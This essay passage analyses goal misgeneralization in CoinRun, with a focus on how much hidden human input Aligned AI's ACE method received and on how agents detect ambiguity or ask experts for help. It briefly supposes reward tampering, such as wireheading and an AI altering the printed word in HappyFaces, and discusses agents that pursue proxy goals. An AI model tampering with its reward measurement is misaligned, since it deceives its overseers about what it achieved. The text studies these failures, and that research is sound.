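*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) considers learners that search labelled data from several environments for features that predict the label in all of them. It proves that if the misleading feature behaves the same way in every environment, the right features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. CoinRun's original training levels are an example of such environments.

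If labels are needed, it matters which examples a person sees. A common approach is to choose the examples on which a model is least certain. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains why this fails when the model has learned a misleading feature. The model is then confidently wrong about the examples that would expose the mistake, so they are not chosen. Two heads that have learned different features would disagree on those examples however confident each head was, which is a good reason to choose examples by disagreement.

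## What the CoinRun method was told, and whether it detected anything

Armstrong and colleagues write that ACE got no reward information in the new CoinRun levels, "either explicitly or implicitly". But people helped in other ways, by choosing which levels ACE was given, how they were presented and probably how many goals it had to find. The training rewards could not single out the coin, so how impressive the result is depends partly on how much these choices contributed.

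Armstrong had described this kind of help in 2022 on *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. His example was a programmer who tells a filter that articles written as lists are likely to be clickbait. The rule looks technical but contains a value judgement, because clickbait attracts people's attention without being good for them. He expected that programmers' choices about how to extend a concept would also encode a lot of knowledge about human preferences, perhaps without the programmers realizing it. He did not consider this a flaw, provided the result worked.

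### An inventory of the help

In the table, "documented" means Aligned AI described the item in 2023, and "inferred" means the item is likely, based on the version of ACE published in 2025.

| Information or choice | Status | How it could narrow the search |
|---|---|---|
| Levels with the coin already moved | Documented | Separates the coin from the right-hand end |
| Exploration mainly to the right | Documented, but not who chose it | Takes the agent past many coins |
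| Two recent screens and the action | Documented | Rules out goals that don't show in a moment of play |
| Two candidate goals | Documented as the output; inferred as a number fixed in advance | Matches the number of goals people had in mind |
| An assumed mix rate | Undisclosed; inferred | Indicates how many conflicts to look for |
| The network and any earlier training | Undisclosed | Makes some features easier to learn |
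| Tuning | Undisclosed | Could favour settings that find the coin |
| Whether recordings stopped at the coin | Undisclosed | Could mark the coin as special without a reward |
| A person's answer | Documented, though mostly as a possibility | Chooses between the two goals |

Armstrong and colleagues do not report giving ACE a list of features or possible goals, a coin detector, or a map of the walls.

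The moved coins are probably the most important hint. On AXRP, Armstrong explained why using pictures of one handwritten digit above another. In the labelled pictures, the digits are either both zeros or both ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every small piece of either digit also predicts the label, so there are hundreds of features. The unlabelled pictures determine which of these a method will separate. It will separate top from bottom if those pictures pair a zero with a one, or the left half from the right if they combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another.

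In ordinary CoinRun levels, many things accompany the reward, including the coin, the wall and a long run to the right. Langosco and colleagues already knew which confusion they wanted to expose, so they built test levels that moved the coin and left the wall where it was. Anyone who takes the moved-coin test gets this hint about which features to separate, so using it isn't cheating. But a new situation outside the laboratory would probably break many links between features and reward at once, most of them unimportant.

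The exploration also affected which goals ACE could distinguish. A game state can show the agent at the coin, at the right-hand end, at both or at neither. The training data labels "both" as a success and "neither" as a failure. If the new levels add $m$ further kinds of state, each could be a success or a failure, so $2^m$ rules fit. Suppose the agent touched some coins in its first 50 time steps but never reached an end without a coin. Then $m=1$, and the only question is whether touching a coin is enough, so two candidate goals cover every possibility. If the agent also reached some ends without coins, then $m=2$ and four rules fit (the coin, the end, either one, or both together), of which ACE returned two.

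The agent can't have touched many coins. At the same rate as Aligned AI's crude rightward mover, it would have touched about 28 in 50 levels, and the limit of 50 time steps probably lowered that number. An agent that wandered at random would presumably have found even fewer. The habit of moving right may have come from the original training, in which case nobody added any information, but if a person scripted it, it was a useful hint.

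The input format is a weaker hint. Two screens and an action can show the agent touching a coin, but not whether it finished quickly or visited the whole level, so ACE could not have proposed those goals. The way levels end might have revealed more, because a recording that stopped when the agent touched a coin would single out the coin even without any reward. The team's statement about implicit information suggests that they avoided this, but they don't explain how.

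Daniels and colleagues also chose the number of heads, training two in all their experiments. When the AXRP host asked about the two classifiers in HappyFaces, Armstrong replied that having only two "is a human judgment of what features are important".

Armstrong and colleagues don't report how many settings they tried, or whether they chose among them by counting coins, which would have used the true reward.

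Suppose that 1,000 rules fit the training rewards. Picking out one of them takes $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits of information. The person's answer supplies one bit, and the other roughly nine have to come from the new levels, the network's inductive bias and the developers' choices. The company accurately describes its query as a single bit, but that figure covers only the last step in choosing the rule.

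### The coloured bars, and what a head has learned

When Armstrong announced the CoinRun result, he argued that ACE's methods needed no preprocessing and no human input except the one bit. Pairing the screens and drawing a grey bar for the action are, strictly speaking, preprocessing, but they give the method no information about coins.

Armstrong supported his case with another demonstration, in which the labelled pictures showed smiling faces above a red bar and frowning faces above a blue one. A coloured bar is much simpler than a facial expression, and neural networks tend to learn the simplest feature that works, but ACE still separated the two. This matters for CoinRun because Armstrong considers "go right" simpler than "get the coin", so a method that found only the simplest rule would never propose the coin. He gave no accuracy or mix rate, so it is hard to judge how difficult the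 task was. Later tests by Daniels and colleagues make the general claim credible, though, because most of their datasets also paired an easier feature with a harder one.

A network's earlier training also affects what it learns easily. Brown and Young trained most of their maze agents on two goals, one after the other. When the goals shared a feature, the agents valued the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. Evidently, a feature that already works can stop a network from learning another, and the second head has to overcome this effect.

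A commenter on Armstrong's announcement was impressed by the coloured bars but wondered how the method could work without a lot of pretraining or specialized knowledge. They also asked how anyone could know that the choice was really between "smile or frown" and "red or blue". Nobody seems to have replied.

An earlier Aligned AI demonstration suggests partial answers to both questions. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated an old story about a tank detector that had learned to recognize the weather instead. They took CLIP, an image model that OpenAI had trained on millions of captioned pictures, and trained it further on bright photographs of tanks and dark photographs of forests. The resulting classifier sorted new pictures by brightness. Their method then found a second classifier that sorted them by whether they contained a tank. CLIP's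 earlier training very likely helped, because the model had probably already learned something about tanks. It is unknown whether the CoinRun network had comparable help.

To find out what the second classifier had learned, Leask and colleagues looked at the pictures on which the two classifiers disagreed most. They considered the two most extreme pictures sufficient. But two pictures differ in many ways, and a classifier that detected large metal objects might well have led them to the same two. The images in the CoinRun query have this problem too. An agent touching a coin in the middle of a level fits "get the coin", but it also fits "touch anything small and yellow" or "touch a coin while moving right", so the person's answer could select a head that has learned any of these.

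Checking the head takes more answers than choosing it. Suppose it is wrong about a share $e$ of the states on which the candidate goals conflict. The chance that it is nevertheless right about $n$ such states, picked at random, is

$$(1-e)^n.$$

If $e$ is 5%, a single randomly chosen state would reveal the problem only one time in twenty, and it takes 59 such states to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. The image in the query was chosen for its high score rather than at random, so it is even weaker evidence about the other states.

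A better check is to change one feature at a time. Langosco and colleagues did this by showing their agent's critic images with and without a coin, and the HappyFaces validation set does it by including every combination of face and word. Aligned AI could have used $R_1$ to score the same CoinRun screens with the coin erased or replaced by another object. It reported no such test, so the evidence that $R_1$ tracks coins is the behaviour of the agent trained on it, especially when it turned back for a coin.

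### When one goal rules out the other

The prudent agent avoids the need for an answer by averaging the two rewards, which helps only when it can pursue both goals.

In Brown and Young's mazes, it can't. Reaching the goal object earns 1 and ends the episode, while every other step costs 0.1. Suppose an agent trained to reach a red cross is put in a maze with a red ring four steps away and a blue cross nine steps away, and that reaching either one ends the episode. The intended goal could be the colour or the shape, so the agent averages the two rewards. Each object is then worth half a point, less the cost of the steps before the last:

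$$\text{red ring: } \tfrac12 - 3(0.1) = 0.2, \qquad \text{blue cross: } \tfrac12 - 8(0.1) = -0.3.$$

The prudent agent cannot compromise between the ring and the cross, so it goes to the closer one, which here is the ring. Distance has nothing to do with what the designer wanted, and if the designer wanted crosses, the agent fails completely.

On AXRP, Armstrong suggested that a system could combine possible values more cautiously by adding their logarithms, which gives each value diminishing returns. Let $s$ be the share of mazes in which the agent goes for the matching colour, and let $p$ and $q$ be its chances of reaching the matching colour and the matching shape when it tries. Ignoring the cost of steps, the plain average is

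$$\tfrac12 sp + \tfrac12(1-s)q,$$

which is highest when the agent always goes for the easier object. The sum of the logarithms is

$$\log(sp)+\log\big((1-s)q\big)=\log s+\log(1-s)+\log(pq),$$

which is highest at $s=\tfrac12$, however hard either object is to reach. The agent would then try to satisfy each possible designer in half of the mazes. This is a fairer way to hedge, but in any particular maze it amounts to tossing a coin. It also works only if the agent takes logarithms of its results over many mazes. In a single maze, one of the two rewards is always zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity whatever the agent does.

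Directly opposed goals are worse still. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, imagined two ways of extending his wish for a high bank balance. One is to always want the balance to be high. The other is to want it high until the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that keeps getting longer, reaches a certain length, and low after that. Past that length, the average of the two is zero, and the agent doesn't care about the balance at all.

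Armstrong agreed that cautious averaging doesn't really work for strictly opposed values, and called it "more a placeholder than a full method". He argued that an arbitrary reversal should be offset by equally arbitrary candidates in which the value suddenly becomes stronger. If no change, a reversal and a doubling get equal weight, the average is $(1-1+2)/3$, or two thirds of the original value, which at least keeps the original direction. Filan pointed out that someone has to justify the weights. Armstrong appealed to simplicity and to two kinds of information about people: the lack of such reversals in other human values, and what people say about how their preferences should behave.

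### Choosing without a person

Armstrong also wrote in his announcement that Aligned AI already had methods for choosing the best reward without human feedback, and that he would describe them another day. The company does not seem to have published such a method for CoinRun since. In their 2025 paper, Daniels and colleagues expect users to choose with a small number of true labels from the new data, except in the sensor experiment, where the choice is based on an assumption about tampering.

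In 2022 Armstrong listed several ways to choose among candidate goals, most of which would not identify the coin as the goal. One was to prefer the simplest candidate, which he said would select "go right". Another was to act conservatively across the candidates, as the prudent agent does, without choosing one.

A third was to exclude wireheading, in which a system takes control of its reward measurement instead of achieving what the reward should measure. Armstrong gave a 40% chance that a formula could define wireheading well enough to exclude it. Such a formula might help with HappyFaces, where he thought an AI could learn to alter the printed word. It would not help in CoinRun, because neither the coin nor the wall is a measurement of reward.

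He also proposed using an idealized form of human feedback, or people's preferences about their own preferences. A system that knew enough about people might well guess that they put coins in games for players to collect. Nobody would then have to answer questions during the test, but the choice of goal would still depend on knowledge about people that the levels do not contain.

Another commenter on the announcement thought that any AI capable of science would solve the problem by experiment. It would notice the two hypotheses, give them roughly equal odds, and try each one or ask a person. Trying each one would not work here because the new levels give the agent no rewards, so neither getting the coin nor reaching the end would show which goal was right.

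Armstrong told Filan that people wrongly thought his approach relied on human feedback, which he called "a practical stopgap for current systems" and did not expect to work in the end. His best reply is that choosing the right goal is easier than getting it onto the list. He considers the latter one of the bigger challenges and thinks most of the problem is solved once the goal is there. That seems right for CoinRun, where almost anyone could choose between the two images, but it is less reassuring when the list is long or when a picture can't show what a goal means.

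### Did ACE notice that anything had changed?

Armstrong said in the same interview that a concept can have one reasonable extension or several. A car painted a new colour is obviously still a car, but the everyday idea of temperature has at least two extensions, the quantity physicists measure and the feeling of being hot or cold. A method that detects ambiguity should return one answer for the car and at least two for temperature.

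In the only CoinRun experiment that Aligned AI reported, the coins had always moved and ACE returned two goals. The experiment can't show whether ACE would have behaved differently if the coins had stayed in place. The company could have tested this by running ACE on another 50 levels with the coin at the right-hand end, where the two goals never conflict. The correct result would have been a single goal and no question.

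The 2025 version of ACE would probably not give that result by itself. If its assumed minimum mix rate is above zero, it has to search for disagreements even when none exist. A high loss could serve as a warning, but how to set the threshold is still unsolved, and the heads could keep the loss low by disagreeing about something irrelevant, such as the background. A person might then see two images of the agent getting a coin next to the wall, and a one-bit answer couldn't indicate that both show success.

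False alarms matter more when real ambiguity is rare. Suppose that one batch of new levels in a hundred is ambiguous, and that a detector catches 90% of the ambiguous batches but also raises an alarm for 10% of the others. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.01}{0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.99}\approx 0.08,$$

or about one in twelve. For a method that always asks, it is one in a hundred. A person who has to answer that many pointless questions may stop reading them carefully.

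The blockchain example raises a deeper difficulty, because some feature of the world always has a value that no system has seen before. Armstrong agreed that concepts constantly break down in this way, but replied that people can easily tell which changes matter and that only a limited number of the possible extensions are useful. But a detector that ignores the blockchain and responds to the coin must already contain some of that human judgement. Although the moved coins are visible in the data, the detector still needs outside information to decide which visible changes are worth asking about.

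Testing the agent on levels with unmoved coins would also have checked its skill. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested their agents on levels where the true and proxy goals agree. On 256 levels where the goals differ, they also measured how much proxy reward the agents collected, although they had never trained them on that reward. This helped them show that low scores came from pursuing the wrong goal and not from poor play. The same two measurements would show whether the ACE agent still played ordinary levels well and how much it had given up running to the right-hand end.

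### Agents that decide when to ask

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tests detection more directly. The researchers trained one agent on ordinary CoinRun levels and a second, the expert, on levels with moved coins and the true reward. They then put the first agent in 1,000 levels with moved coins. Whenever the first agent's uncertainty passed a threshold, the expert chose the next move. The experiment shows whether an agent can detect when it needs help, but not whether it can recover the goal without goal labels, because the expert had learned from them.

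The researchers tried five measures of uncertainty, all based on the probabilities the agent gave to its possible moves. Help improved the agent's score under every measure, even when the agent asked very rarely. But it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin, and hardly ever when it came across a coin in the middle of a level. The researchers suggest the agent may have been reacting to the level not ending as expected, which is a sign of a mistake it had already made.

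The number of requests was no more informative. The researchers set each threshold from the agent's behaviour in ordinary levels, so that a 20% threshold, for example, would be passed in 20% of the time steps there. Each threshold apparently led to requests in nearly the same percentage of time steps in the new levels, where the coins had moved.

They also tried an anomaly detector, which learns what ordinary screens look like and measures how unusual a new one is. It did better than the uncertainty measures, especially when it used the agent's internal representation of the screen. But an agent that asked for the expert's help at random clearly beat the uncertainty measures and did about as well as the anomaly detector, so most of the benefit seems to have come from having an expert play part of the level. The researchers found no correlation between the anomaly detector's requests for help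 and the appearance of a misplaced coin.

The researchers then trained two more policies to decide when to ask for help, this time using the true reward in the new levels, to see how much better an agent could do. The policy that saw the screen asked 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The other policy saw only the first agent's internal representation. It asked 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without one, and tended to ask near ledges, where coins were often found. The researchers conclude that the first agent's representation probably doesn't include the coin.

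If Aligned AI's standard agent was similar, a method that used only its existing representation could hardly have produced a reward for getting coins. ACE probably trained a new network on the screens, or retrained the existing one, and so learned a feature that ordinary training had left out. That is an achievement in listing possible goals, but it doesn't show that ACE could detect when a list was needed.

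*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), by the same four researchers, introduces a larger benchmark for asking experts for help and compares 23 methods in 19 environments. CoinRun is one of them, but its new levels differ in difficulty and not in the position of the coin, so it tests whether an agent notices that it lacks skill, which is a different problem from having the wrong goal. No method was the best in more than three environments, and asking at random again did surprisingly well. As of 2026, nobody seems to have published a measurement of false alarms on the moved-coin test itself.

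In this benchmark, a method's threshold has to be set without access to the new levels. Danesh and colleagues choose it by simulating the test in the old levels, with the trained agent as the expert and a poorly trained agent as the one that needs help. In most environments, thresholds chosen this way did almost as well as thresholds chosen with access to the real test, but CoinRun was one of two notable exceptions. The simulation also requires a rough idea of how well the trained agent will score in the new levels, so that the poorly trained one can be made about equally weak. The researchers consider this a minimal assumption, and argue that nobody could predict performance in the new levels without knowing something about how they differ from the old ones.
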